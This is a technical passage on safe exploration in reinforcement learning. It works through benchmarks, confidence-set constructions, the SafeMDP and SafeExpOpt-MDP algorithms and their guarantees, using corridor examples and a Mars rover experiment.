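At ε = 0.3 the expansion stops before cell 3, and the rover can only collect 0.1 per step. The value of cell 0 is then 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0. Over the whole range of ε, the value of cell 0 changes only once:

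| Accuracy | Safely learnable set | V*(0) |
|---|---|---|
| ε up to 0.2 | all five cells | 7.561 |
| ε above 0.2, up to 0.4 | {0, 1, 2} | 1.0 |
| ε above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {0, 1} | 1.0 |
| ε above 0.5 | {0} | 1.0 |

V* never rises as ε grows, because the set can only shrink. Any policy that stays in the smaller set also stays in the larger one, where the rover may have better options. But the size of a drop in V* has little to do with how many cells the set loses. V* at cell 0 stays the same when the set shrinks from three cells to one between ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.6, but it falls by 87% when ε rises just above 0.2, which also removes two cells.

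A small ε does not guarantee a small loss either. Suppose g(2) is 1 + ε/2 and the rest of the corridor is as before. With perfect measurements, the rover can certify cell 3 from cell 2 because 1 + ε/2 − 1 is positive, but with accuracy ε it cannot, because 1 + ε/2 − ε − 1 is negative. The loss in cell 0 is 6.561 whether ε is 0.1 or 0.0001. The loss is even larger when the rich cell is next to the seed and there is almost no reward anywhere else. It then comes close to R_max/(1 − γ), the upper bound on what any policy can earn, where R_max is the highest reward. A bound on the loss that holds for every map is therefore too loose to be useful.

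On any single map, the set and therefore V* usually stop changing once ε is small enough. The exception is when a certification test holds with equality. For example, if g(2) were exactly 1, every positive ε would cut off cell 3, and V*(0) would jump at ε = 0.

Errors in the reward are much less harmful than errors in g. If the rover misjudges every reward by at most 0.01, the value it calculates for any policy is off by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and halving the bound on the reward error halves the bound on the value error. The effect of an error in g isn't proportional to its size, because g determines whether a state is available at all.

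The same jump can occur when the dynamics are unknown and the constraint limits an expected total cost. For this setting, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare their algorithm with the best policy among those that meet the cost limit with a margin ξ and are connected, by a continuous path of other such policies, to those known to be safe beforehand. They point out that a smaller margin can merge separate regions of policies. A slight decrease in ξ can therefore add a whole region containing a much better policy to the comparison.

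### Four benchmarks

V* is only one of several values against which one could measure a safe algorithm. From high to low, there are four natural choices:

- V_free is the value of the best policy when there is no safety constraint.
- V_safe is the value of the best policy that is truly safe, meaning that g(s_t) ≥ h at every step, whether or not an agent could have known this in advance.
- V_exact is the value of the best policy that stays in R̄_0(S₀), the set that an agent could certify with perfect measurements.
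- V* is the value of the best policy that stays in R̄_ε(S₀).

For any starting state in the seed, V_free ≥ V_safe ≥ V_exact ≥ V*, because each value is optimized over a subset of the policies allowed for the previous one. Every policy that stays in R̄_ε(S₀) also stays in R̄_0(S₀). By the Lipschitz condition, every state in R̄_0(S₀) is truly safe, so a policy that stays there satisfies the constraint.

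V_safe can exceed V_exact because a truly safe policy need not be able to return. Suppose the one-way valley now lies beside cell 0 instead of cell 2 and has a reward of 1. A policy that enters the valley and stays there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and never violates the constraint, so V_safe(0) = 10. The safely learnable set still excludes the valley, so V_exact(0) remains 7.561, the value of driving to cell 4.

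The 120 by 70 metre area of Mars in Turchetta and colleagues' experiment contained such a place, a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Their algorithm explored the safe ground around the crater without entering it. If the bottom of the crater were safe and had the best samples, V_safe would include their value but V* would not.

To separate V_free from V_safe, the example also needs an unsafe place worth visiting. Let the corridor continue beyond cell 4 with cell 5, which has a safety value of 0.7 and a reward of 0.1, and cell 6, which has a safety value of −0.2 and a reward of 5. With the valley still beside cell 0, all four benchmarks now differ at ε = 0.3:

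| Benchmark | Best plan from cell 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V_free | drive to cell 6 and stay | 30.59 |
| V_safe | drop into the valley | 10 |
| V_exact | drive to cell 4 and stay | 7.561 |
| V* | stay in cell 0 | 1.0 |

V_free is the wrong standard for a rover because it includes a reward of 5 per step forever for staying on an unsafe cell and leaves out any harm the rover could suffer there.

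V_safe is a more serious candidate. To compute it, one can delete all unsafe states from the map, then repeatedly delete every state whose actions all lead to deleted states until nothing changes. From each remaining state, the agent can stay safe forever. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a similar notion for agents that do not know the dynamics. It defines a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs in which every state meets the constraint and every pair leads to a state that also has an action in the zone. The maximum feasible zone is the union of all such zones. It does not require the agent to return to the starting region, so with an accurate model it would include the valley.

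But V_safe can also be unattainable. If g(2) is 0.9 and there is no valley, V_safe(0) is 7.561 but V_exact(0) is only 1.0, because the expansion stops at cell 2 even with perfect measurements. In this corridor, the rover lacks the information to go further without risking a violation. V_safe also exceeds V_exact in the valley example, but there the rover can certify the valley from cell 0 and stays out only because it must be able to return.

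### Measuring an algorithm against V*

The main advantage of V* is that an algorithm can reach it once it has explored enough. A rover may earn much less than V_safe because its algorithm is poor or because no algorithm could do better on that map. But if it still earns much less than V* after exploration, the algorithm is at fault. It may, for example, have stopped too early or chosen the wrong cells to visit.

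V* also simplifies the mathematics. After complete exploration, the certified states include all of R̄_ε(S₀), so the agent can follow every policy that the benchmark allows. Wachi and Sui begin their comparison with this fact, which implies that a maximum over the certified set is at least as high as the same maximum over R̄_ε(S₀). This step would fail for V_exact because the certified states may not include all of R̄_0(S₀).

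However, a policy can be close to V* and still earn little reward. At ε = 0.3, a rover that never leaves cell 0 earns a total of 1.0 and matches V*, although a rover with better measurements could earn 7.561. The designer chooses ε, and accepting cruder measurements makes the benchmark easier to reach. Two algorithms that are both within 0.1 of V* may therefore collect very different rewards if they use different values of ε.

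An algorithm can also beat V*. If the rover's measurements turn out better than ε requires, it may certify the whole corridor and earn 7.561 against a benchmark of 1.0. It could also do better by dropping the return requirement once exploration is over. After exploring the corridor, it could drive back to cell 0 and enter the valley as its last move. From then on it would earn 10. It would have to know the valley's reward without having been there, which is plausible because the agent in Wachi and Sui's synthetic test could observe the reward and safety of neighbouring cells. A benchmark that required returnability only during exploration would include this plan.

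Even V* is too high a standard during exploration, because it assumes a policy that knows r and the safely learnable set from the start. Suppose the rover at ε = 0.1 has to spend ten steps measuring in cell 0 and then drives straight to cell 4. Its total discounted reward from the beginning is 0.65 + 0.9¹⁰ × 7.561, or about 3.29, which is less than half of V*(0). Comparisons with V* therefore count only the reward the agent earns from its current state onwards, after it has finished exploring.

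It is not always clear which benchmark a paper uses. Murali and colleagues describe theirs as the value of the optimal policy "restricted to the safe space" and, in the proof, to "the safe and reachable states". This could mean V_safe or something closer to V*. In the corridor where g(2) is 0.9, V_safe and V* differ by 6.561 in cell 0, and an algorithm that certifies states with the Lipschitz bound, as theirs does, cannot close that gap by taking more measurements. Their guarantee of near-optimality can therefore hold in general only if the benchmark excludes states that the agent cannot certify.

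Experiments may use a different standard from the theorems. Wachi and Sui prove their results relative to V*, but in their simulations they divide each algorithm's reward by that of an agent that knows both the reward and safety functions from the start. That agent does not need to certify anything and could aim for V_safe. A score below 1 may reflect time spent exploring, safe states the algorithm could not certify, or a poor policy on the states it did certify, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes.

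## Why the Bellman equation cannot be solved directly

Wachi and Sui note that an agent cannot solve the Bellman equation for V* directly, because it knows neither the reward nor the safety function. The two unknowns enter the equation in different places:

V*(s) = max over actions a with f(s, a) in R̄_ε(S₀) of { r(s′) + γ V*(s′) }

The reward r stands inside the maximum. The safety function g determines which actions the maximum includes.

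Suppose the rover knows the set but has to estimate the rewards. It has measured a reward of 0.1 in cell 0 of the corridor, and it uses a GP with a length scale of 2, a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Its mean estimate is then 0.099 for cell 0 and 0.013 for cell 4, where the true reward is 1. If the rover acts on these estimates, it stays in cell 0. It loses a lot of reward this way, but it can still correct the error later. If it drives to cell 4 after a hundred steps, it earns 1 per step from then on.

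If the rover leaves a safe cell out of the set of cells it considers safe, the error is harmless because later measurements can add the cell, but if it includes an unsafe cell, it may discover the error only by driving there.

At the start, the rover cannot write the equation down because it does not know which cells belong to the set. For example, whether cell 3 belongs depends on g(2), and the rover has to drive to cell 2 to measure that. In the corridor, the set could be {0}, {0, 1}, and so on up to all five cells, so there are five possible equations.

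### Two worlds that look the same from the seed

Without assumptions about g, no algorithm can safely determine which equation is correct. To prove this, we compare the usual corridor with a second one that differs only in cell 1, where g is −0.1 instead of 1.4. The seed is {0} in both, and the rover knows no Lipschitz constant or norm bound.

An algorithm chooses each action on the basis of its past measurements, possibly with the help of random numbers. Until the rover first enters cell 1, all its measurements come from cell 0, where the two corridors are identical. The probability p that it ever enters cell 1 is therefore the same in both. In the second corridor entering is a violation, so an algorithm that is safe with probability at least 1 − δ must have p ≤ δ. The same p applies in the first corridor, where the rover's expected return is then at most

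(1 − δ) × 1.0 + δ × 7.561

For δ = 5%, this is 1.33, although a rover that knew which corridor it was in could earn 7.561. Measuring cell 0 for longer does not help, because the measurements there are the same in both corridors.

Assuming that g has a Lipschitz constant of 1 removes the problem, because it rules out the second corridor, where g falls by 1.6 from one cell to the next. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They call the task hopeless without any assumptions, and they assume both a safe seed and a Lipschitz constant. Turchetta and colleagues carried both assumptions over to MDPs.

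*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a similar dilemma called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. It cannot ignore an untried action, because that action might lead to the high reward, but trying it could leave the agent with low reward forever. The rover is slightly better off because it can always stay in the seed, but it gives up reward by doing so.

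Plaut and colleagues sort the ways out of the dilemma into three groups: assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. The seed and the Lipschitz constant are prior knowledge. Help alone is not enough, because Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result also assumes that the agent could learn the mentor's kind of policy if there were no risk of catastrophe.

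The 2025 paper also criticises a common measure of success that compares the agent with the best policy only from the agent's current state onwards. By that measure, an agent that has entered Hell does perfectly well, because its actions there make no difference. Comparisons with V* also start from the current state, but they avoid this problem because the safety constraint applies separately and the agent can always move between any two states in the safely learnable set.

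### Three shortcuts

Even with a seed and a Lipschitz constant, the rover needs a substitute for the unknown set. Three simple choices are to trust the mean estimates of g, to treat every uncertain cell as safe, or to plan only with cells it has already certified.

Two corridors with L = 1 are enough to test them. The open corridor is the usual one, with safety values 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5. The blocked corridor has safety values 1.5, 1.4, 0.9, −0.1 and 0, so cell 3 is unsafe. The rover knows the rewards, which are 0.1 in cells 0 to 3 and 1 in cell 4, so only g is unknown.

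| Plan | Open corridor | Blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the mean estimates | reaches cell 4, earns 7.561 | enters unsafe cell 3 |
| Treat uncertain cells as safe | reaches cell 4, earns 7.561 | enters unsafe cell 3 |
| Use only certified cells | may stay in cell 0, earns 1.0 | may stay in cell 0, earns 1.0 |
| Benchmark V*(0) | 7.561 | 1.0 |

For the first plan, suppose the rover uses the same kind of GP for g as for the reward. In the blocked corridor it drives right and measures 1.5, 1.4 and 0.9 in the first three cells. Its mean estimates are then 0.38 for cell 3 and 0.05 for cell 4, both above the threshold of 0, so the plan is to drive on. But the standard deviation at cell 3 is 0.32, so the rover's model gives a 12% chance that the cell is unsafe, which the mean alone does not show.

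In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel found the same flaw in plans based on average transitions. Suppose a gate on a rover's way home is equally likely to be always open or always shut. Averaging the two cases gives a gate that opens half the time, so the plan assumes the rover will eventually get home if it keeps trying, even though it never will if the gate is shut. In their Mars simulation, enforcing a safety level of 0.98 using average transitions did as badly as having no safety constraint.

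The second plan applies optimism, a standard principle for learning about rewards, to safety. In the blocked corridor, the upper bound on g(3) is about 1.0 after the three measurements, so the rover drives on.

Sui and colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm is optimistic about safety. In their problem, reward and safety are the same function, which must stay above a threshold. They compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which always tries the option with the highest upper bound, even if that option hasn't been certified as safe. In one test, the algorithms recommended films, and the threshold was the average rating. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, the fourth film GP-UCB recommended, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below the threshold. GP-UCB also soon chose unsafe settings in a test that used data on electrical spinal cord stimulation in rats.

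In the Mars experiment of Turchetta and colleagues, a rover used a transition model that treated the terrain as flat, so it could plan routes through any cell. It crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action.

The third plan is safe, but it can leave the rover where it started. From cell 0 the rover can certify cell 1, because 1.5 − 1 is positive even after a deduction for noise. Both cells have a reward of 0.1, so the best value within {0, 1} is 1.0, which the rover achieves by staying put. It then never measures g(1), never certifies cell 2 and never learns that it could have reached cell 4. From cell 0 the rover cannot distinguish this corridor from the blocked one, where staying put is optimal.

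A rover that was also unsure of the rewards would explore a little more. It would visit newly certified cells in case their rewards were high, and would learn about safety on the way. Sui and colleagues tested such a rule, Safe-UCB, which picks the certified option with the highest upper bound. Across 100 random functions with 100 seeds each, Safe-UCB ended further from the best reachable value than SafeOpt on average. This happened because it sometimes ignored low-value options at the edge of the certified set, which were useful only for learning about options further out, and got stuck at a local optimum.

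### Planning over beliefs

In principle, a rover can calculate what a measurement is worth. It has to treat its own knowledge as part of the state. Let b be its belief, a probability distribution over the possible functions r and g, and let b′ be the belief after it has moved to s′ and taken a measurement there. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = max over permitted actions a of { E[r(s′)] + γ E[V(s′, b′)] }

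where the permitted actions are those that lead to a state the rover can certify under b. The second expectation is over the measurements that the rover might obtain.

Suppose the rover is in cell 1 and already knows that cell 2 is safe. It considers it equally likely that g(2) is 1.2, in which case it can go on to cell 4, or 0.9, in which case it can go no further. A measurement in cell 2 would settle the matter. From cell 2, the best value is 9.1 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so the value of driving there is

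0.1 + 0.9 × (½ × 9.1 + ½ × 1.0) = 4.645

Staying in cell 1 is worth only 1.0, so the rover drives to cell 2. The reward there is no higher, but the rover may learn that the way is open.

This equation has no unknowns once the designer has chosen a prior, but it has far too many states. With a fixed kernel and noise level, the rover can summarise its belief by the number of measurements in each cell and their averages for r and g. Wachi and Sui's 20 × 20 test grid has 800 such averages. Rounding each to one of ten values would still leave 10⁸⁰⁰ combinations, before counting the numbers of measurements or the rover's position. Looking only ten steps ahead is not much easier, because with five actions and a hundred possible pairs of rounded measurements at each step, the plan has about 10²⁷ branches.

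Moldovan and Abbeel's proof that safe exploration is NP-hard shows that size is not the only obstacle. They translated 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a map. The puzzle asks whether a list of clauses, each with three options, can all be true together. On the map, the way home leads through one junction per clause, and the agent can pass a junction only if at least one of that clause's options is true. The agent does not know which options are true. It has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so an efficient safety check would solve every such puzzle efficiently. The proof concerns uncertain transitions and does not automatically apply to a rover that knows its transitions but is uncertain about g.

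Wachi, Sui and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (2018), wrote a simpler equation over beliefs, in which the agent updates its belief about r within the plan but keeps its belief about g fixed. They still found it very difficult to solve. In the example, the simplification also removes the advantage of cell 2, because the rover no longer expects to learn anything about safety there. Cell 3 therefore remains uncertified throughout the plan, and driving to cell 2 is worth only 1.0. Wachi and colleagues had to account for the value of learning about safety in another way, which requires two sets of states.

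### The pessimistic and the optimistic safe set

The rover cannot compute the safely learnable set, but it can compute one set from its lower bounds on g and another from its upper bounds. The pessimistic safe set X⁻ starts as the seed S₀. In each round t the rover first applies the Lipschitz test with the lower bounds l_t:

S_t⁻ = { s : l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in X⁻_{t−1} }

It then keeps only the states that it can reach and return from:

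X_t⁻ = S_t⁻ ∩ R^reach(X⁻_{t−1}) ∩ R̄^ret( S_t⁻, X⁻_{t−1} )

The operators are the same as in the definition of the safely learnable set, with the lower bound l_t in place of g − ε. The agent may visit only the states in X⁻.

For the optimistic safe set X⁺, Wachi and Sui replace the lower bound with the upper bound u_t:

S_t⁺ = { s : u_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in X⁺_{t−1} }

X_t⁺ = S_t⁺ ∩ R^reach(X⁺_{t−1}) ∩ R̄^ret( S_t⁺, X⁺_{t−1} )

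In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta and colleagues start X⁺ as the whole map. If X⁺ also started from the seed, it could grow by only one step per round and would at first exclude distant states for no good reason. In each later round, they rebuild X⁺ from X⁻ by applying the optimistic test repeatedly until it adds no more states. They also subtract ε from the upper bound, since the agent can learn g only to that accuracy.

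If all the confidence intervals are correct, l never exceeds g, so X⁻ lies inside R̄_0(S₀), the set that could be certified with perfect measurements. Likewise, u is never below g, so X⁺ contains R̄_ε(S₀), the set on which V* is defined. If X⁺ were rebuilt in this way without deducting ε, it would contain all of R̄_0(S₀).

In the blocked corridor, one measurement of 1.5 in cell 0 gives an interval from 1.29 to 1.68 there. The lower bound certifies cell 1 (1.29 − 1 = 0.29), so X⁻ is {0, 1}. The upper bounds in cells 1 to 3 are all above 2, so X⁺ contains the whole corridor. The rover then measures 1.4 in cell 1 and 0.9 in cell 2. After five measurements of 0.9 in cell 2, the upper bound there is 0.99, which is just too low to certify cell 3 even optimistically. Both sets are now {0, 1, 2}, so the rover has nothing left to explore.

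States outside X⁺ can be safe, although Wachi and Sui describe them as unsafe with high probability. The rover may never be able to certify them from the cells it can visit, as with cell 3 in the earlier corridor where g(2) was 0.9 and every cell was safe.

The 2018 paper draws the line elsewhere. There a state counts as unsafe if

u_t(s′) + L·d(s, s′) ≤ h for some s′

or if the agent can certify the state but cannot return from it. Every state that is neither certified nor unsafe is uncertain. In the blocked corridor, cell 3 remains uncertain however often the rover measures cell 2, because 0.9 + 1 is well above 0.

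### SafeExpOpt-MDP

Wachi and colleagues used these categories in SafeExpOpt-MDP, an algorithm that pursues safety and reward at the same time. At every step, the agent measures r and g at its current state and updates both GPs and its three classes of states. It then solves two ordinary MDPs, a pessimistic one limited to certified states and an optimistic one that also includes uncertain states. Both add a bonus to the rewards of little-explored states. Value iteration can solve them because they keep the beliefs fixed.

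Call the two resulting value functions J⁻ and J⁺. The agent combines them with a weight η between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With rewards collected on arrival, it moves to the certified state s′ that maximises

r(s′) + γ { η J⁺(s′) + (1 − η) J⁻(s′) }

Optimism thus affects where the agent heads but never lets it enter an uncertain state. The difference J⁺ − J⁻ is how much more reward the agent could earn if all uncertain states turned out to be safe.

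This solves the problem with the third shortcut. In the open corridor with η = ½, the combined value is 4.28 in cell 0 and 4.645 in cell 1, so the rover moves right. Planning over beliefs also gave 4.645 in the earlier example, where the probability that the way was open was ½. The weight η serves as that probability, but the designer sets it in advance, it is the same for every state, and it does not change when the rover learns more.

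Suppose cell 0 now has a reward of 0.6 and the rover knows all the rewards, so it needs no bonus. In the open corridor, driving to cell 4 is still best, with a value of 7.561 against 6.0 for staying in cell 0. In the blocked corridor, staying is best. The rover in cell 0 has certified cells 0 and 1, and J⁻ is 6.0 in both. J⁺ is 7.561 in cell 0 and 8.29 in cell 1. Moving to cell 1 lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the discounted value by 0.9 × 0.729 × η, so the rover moves only if η is above 0.76.

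With η = ½, the value that Wachi and colleagues used in their simulations, the rover stays in cell 0 forever. In the open corridor, this local optimum earns 6.0 instead of 7.561. With η = 0.8, the rover explores and succeeds in the open corridor. In the blocked one, it drives to cell 2 and finds that it cannot certify cell 3. Because cells 3 and 4 remain uncertain, J⁺ still includes the reward in cell 4. The combined score is 7.64 for staying in cell 2 and 7.15 for turning back, so the rover stays there forever and earns 0.1 per step instead of returning to cell 0 to earn 0.6. Every choice of η fails in one of the two corridors. Using the rebuilt X⁺ in place of the uncertain states would fix the second failure, because X⁺ would exclude cells 3 and 4 after a few measurements.

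Wachi and colleagues do prove a theorem about the reward. With high probability, and in all but a limited number of steps, the combined value that the agent computes is close to

η V⁺ + (1 − η) V⁻

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the best values in the optimistic and the pessimistic MDP. This shows that the agent solves its two substitute problems well, but it does not compare the agent's actual reward with V*. With η = ½ in the open corridor, the combined value in cell 0 is 6.78, and the rover computes it without error. The theorem holds perfectly, yet the rover earns 6.0 and could have earned 7.561.

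The two values coincide only if the agent determines which of the relevant uncertain states are safe, and the algorithm does not ensure this. Turchetta and colleagues (2019) object that the algorithm does not actively learn about the constraint, so it cannot guarantee that the agent will find a safe path to a goal even if one exists. In one of Wachi and colleagues' simulations, on terrain near Holden Crater on Mars, the rover started in a safe area with no reward. Nothing distinguished one direction from another, so it moved at random until it came across the region of scientific interest. The algorithm still collected more reward than two earlier methods in their tests, but Wachi and Sui later found that it sometimes got stuck in a local optimum when it had not expanded the safe region far enough.

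## Learning which states are safe: SafeMDP and goal-directed exploration

SafeExpOpt-MDP can miss the best reward because the agent learns about safety only where its reward estimates lead it. In SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues had introduced in 2016, the agent instead ignores the reward and explores until it has certified every state in the safely learnable set.

### The algorithm

In each round t, the agent takes six steps:

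1. It computes a confidence interval for g at every state and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that state.
2. It computes the pessimistic safe set X⁻ from the lower bounds.
3. It looks for expanders. A state s in X⁻ is an expander if u_t(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for at least one state s′ that the agent has not yet certified.
4. It picks the expander with the widest interval.
5. It drives there by the shortest path through certified states.
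6. It measures g there and updates the GP.

The agent stops when there are no expanders left, or when the interval of every expander has a width of at most ε.

The definition of an expander is optimistic because the third step uses the upper bound. The agent checks whether the best plausible measurement at s would certify something new. If it would not, measuring s again is pointless for expanding the set.

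In the corridor with safety values 1.5, 1.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5, the rover needs five measurements. The table assumes the same GP as before, a multiplier of 2, and measurements that happen to equal the true values.

| Round | X⁻ | Expander | Its interval before the measurement | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0} | cell 0 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | {0, 1} | cell 1 | 0.35 to 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2} | cell 2 | 0.35 to 1.71 | 1.2 |
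| 4 | {0, 1, 2} | cell 2 | 0.99 to 1.38 | 1.2 |
| 5 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | cell 3 | 0.30 to 1.49 | 1.6 |
| 6 | all five cells | none | | |

The rover needs a lower bound of 1 in cell 2 to certify cell 3. In round 4 the bound is 0.99, so the rover measures cell 2 again. It certifies cell 4 from cell 3 and stops without visiting cell 4.

The first step matters in round 2, where the GP alone gives cell 1 an upper bound of 2.27 but the rover keeps the bound of 2 from round 1. Intersecting the intervals ensures that X⁻ never shrinks. Without the intersection, one unusually low measurement could lower a cell's bound and remove that cell from X⁻ while the rover was standing in it.

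The drawback is that errors become permanent. In round 5, the interval for cell 3 ends at 1.49 although the true value is 1.6, because a multiplier of 2 is too small for such an uneven function. After the rover measures 1.6 there, the GP gives an interval from 1.34 to 1.72, which contains the true value, but the rover keeps the old upper bound. This does no harm here, and an upper bound that is too low can at worst hide an expander. The more serious error is a lower bound that is too high, which could leave an unsafe cell permanently certified as safe.

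### The drive to the next measurement

The agent plans its route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. The route may have to cross certified states that are not yet in X⁻. For example, suppose a one-way track runs from A to B, C, D and back to A. If the agent certifies the whole track from A, it first adds only B to X⁻, because it can reach only B in one step. From B, it can return to A only through C and D, which are not yet in X⁻. Turchetta and colleagues' pseudocode and proof allow this route, but their description of the algorithm restricts the route to X⁻.

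Choosing the widest interval gets the most information from each measurement but ignores distance. A reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues warned that the robot might oscillate between two distant places. This can happen. Suppose a certified strip of 50 cells has an expander at each end, and the rover needs 16 measurements at each to reach the required accuracy. After each measurement at one end, the interval at the other is at least as wide. If the rover breaks ties in favour of the left end, it crosses the strip 31 times and makes 1,519 moves. If it finished one end before driving to the other, it would need only 49 moves.

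### When the agent stops

The accuracy ε keeps the agent from spending too long on borderline cases. If g(2) were 0.99, the rover could never certify cell 3 from cell 2, and it would need about 400 measurements to bring the upper bound in cell 2 below 1 and rule cell 3 out. With ε = 0.1, the rover stops measuring after about 16, when the interval is 0.1 wide.

However, the stopping rule can end exploration too early if taken literally. X⁻ grows by at most one step per round, even when the agent's data already justify a larger set. Suppose the corridor has eight cells per unit of distance and ε = 0.5. After one measurement of 1.5 in the first cell, the lower bound of 1.29 certifies the next ten cells, but only one of them joins X⁻ in the next round. The two cells in X⁻ then have intervals 0.40 and 0.47 wide, so the rover stops after that round, far short of the safely learnable set. Requiring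 that X⁻ has also stopped growing fixes this.

### Safety that depends on the action

Driving down a slope may be safe when driving up it is not. To handle such cases, Turchetta and colleagues add an extra state s_a for every state s and action a. When the agent takes action a in s, it passes through s_a before arriving at f(s, a). The safety value of s_a is the safety value of taking action a in s, so the algorithm can treat it like any other state's safety value.

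For the Mars rover, the safety value of a move from s to s′ is H(s) − H(s′), where H is the height of the terrain, so it is negative when the rover climbs. The threshold is −tan 25°, or about −0.47 for cells one metre wide, which leaves a margin below the rover's limit of 30°. A half-metre climb between adjacent cells therefore counts as unsafe, while a half-metre drop counts as safe. The GP models the heights, but it also gives an estimate and an uncertainty for the safety value of every move, because the difference between two heights is a linear combination of them.

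### Why the exploration is safe and complete

The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues makes two promises. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ X⁻ ⊆ R̄_0(S₀)

The theorem assumes a safe seed whose states can all reach one another, a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on the norm of g, bounded noise, and a sufficiently large β. Both guarantees depend on every confidence interval containing the true value of g in every round.

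If they do, safety follows by induction. The agent certifies a state s only from a state s′ that it has already certified, and then

h ≤ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ g(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ g(s)

The second inequality holds because the interval is correct, and the third is the Lipschitz condition. Reachability and returnability ensure that a certified path connects any two states in X⁻, so the agent is also safe while moving between measurements. The same chain of inequalities shows that X⁻ never grows beyond R̄_0(S₀).

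The proof that exploration is complete first shows that the intervals must shrink. A measurement at a state with a wide interval yields a lot of information about g, but t measurements together cannot yield more than the maximum information gain Γ_t. The squared widths at the measured states therefore add up to at most CβΓ, where C = 8/ln(1 + σ_n⁻²) and β, in this formula and the ones below, is the square of the multiplier in the confidence intervals. As long as X⁻ does not change, no new expanders appear and no interval becomes wider. The agent always measures the widest one, so the latest width is the smallest so far, and its square is at most the average. After T measurements without a change in X⁻,

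w² ≤ CβΓ/T

so every expander's width is at most ε once T reaches CβΓ/ε².

Suppose that X⁻ still lacks part of R̄_ε(S₀). Then some missing state s passes the benchmark's test from a state s′ in X⁻, meaning that g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. Because u(s′) ≥ g(s′), the state s′ must be an expander unless the agent has already certified s. If s′ is an expander, its interval is at most ε wide, so l(s′) ≥ g(s′) − ε, which is enough to certify s. The same argument applies to every state on the way back from s, so X⁻ must have grown during the T measurements.

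Each time X⁻ grows, it gains at least one state, and it can never have more states than R̄_0(S₀). The total number of measurements is therefore at most about |R̄_0(S₀)| times T, and the theorem gives t as the smallest number for which

t/(βΓ) ≥ C·|R̄_0(S₀)|/ε²

This argument overestimates the number of measurements needed, because it allows a full T measurements for every state and ignores what the agent has already learned. For the corridor with ε = 0.1, a multiplier of 2 (so β = 4) and Γ = 5, the bound is more than 17,000 measurements, while the rover needed five.

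### Counting moves

A rover also has to drive between measurements. Wachi and Sui use SafeMDP's method for the first stage of their own algorithm and give a version of the bound in which t counts moves:

t/(βΓ) ≥ C·|R̄_0(S₀)|·D/ε²

D is the diameter of the MDP, the number of moves between the two states that are furthest apart. (Their formula literally asks for one policy that serves every pair of states. In the corridor no such policy exists, because a policy that drives right in cell 2 can never take the rover from cell 4 to cell 0. They presumably mean the usual definition, which allows a different policy for each pair.)

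Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, R̄_0(S₀) has 500 states, ε = 0.5, D = 40, and βΓ stays at 100. Then C = 8/ln(101) = 1.73, and the bound is

1.73 × 500 × 40 × 100/0.5² ≈ 14 million moves

At one move per minute, this would take 26 years. Halving ε would quadruple the number.

The assumption that βΓ stays at 100 is also optimistic. If the map has 50 places too far apart to provide information about one another, one measurement at each contributes 2.31, so Γ is at least 50 × 2.31 ≈ 115. Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier, with B = 1 and δ = 5%, then makes βΓ about 750, and the bound exceeds 100 million moves.

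Another problem is that Wachi and Sui define D on the whole MDP, where the shortest route may cross unsafe states, but the agent has to travel inside the certified set. On a grid of 20 by 25 cells, no two cells are more than 43 moves apart. If the safe cells form a single track that winds back and forth across the grid, its ends can be 271 moves apart. The bound with D = 43 then does not cover the time the rover may need to travel between expanders. Replacing D with the number of states in R̄_0(S₀) minus one repairs the bound, since a shortest path never visits a state twice. In the example with 500 states, this raises the bound from 14 million moves to 173 million.

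The theorem thus proves that exploration ends, but its bound is useless for planning a mission, so experiments are needed to determine how long exploration takes in practice.

### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP with four baselines on the 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with the inescapable crater. The rover started on fairly level ground near the top of the map. The crater was in the bottom right corner, and a hill the rover could not climb was in the top right. They fixed β at 2 instead of using the theoretical value, and ran each method for 525 iterations or until the rover first attempted an unsafe action.

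SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action. It left out some safe moves near the crater, which the GP would have needed more data to certify. The four baselines did much worse:

| Baseline | How it chose where to go | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| No expanders | measured the most uncertain certified move, whether or not this could expand the safe set | stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
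| No return requirement | drove to certified states without checking for a way back | soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety constraint | measured the most uncertain move anywhere on the map | crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random exploration | chose actions at random | attempted an unsafe action after exploring for a while |

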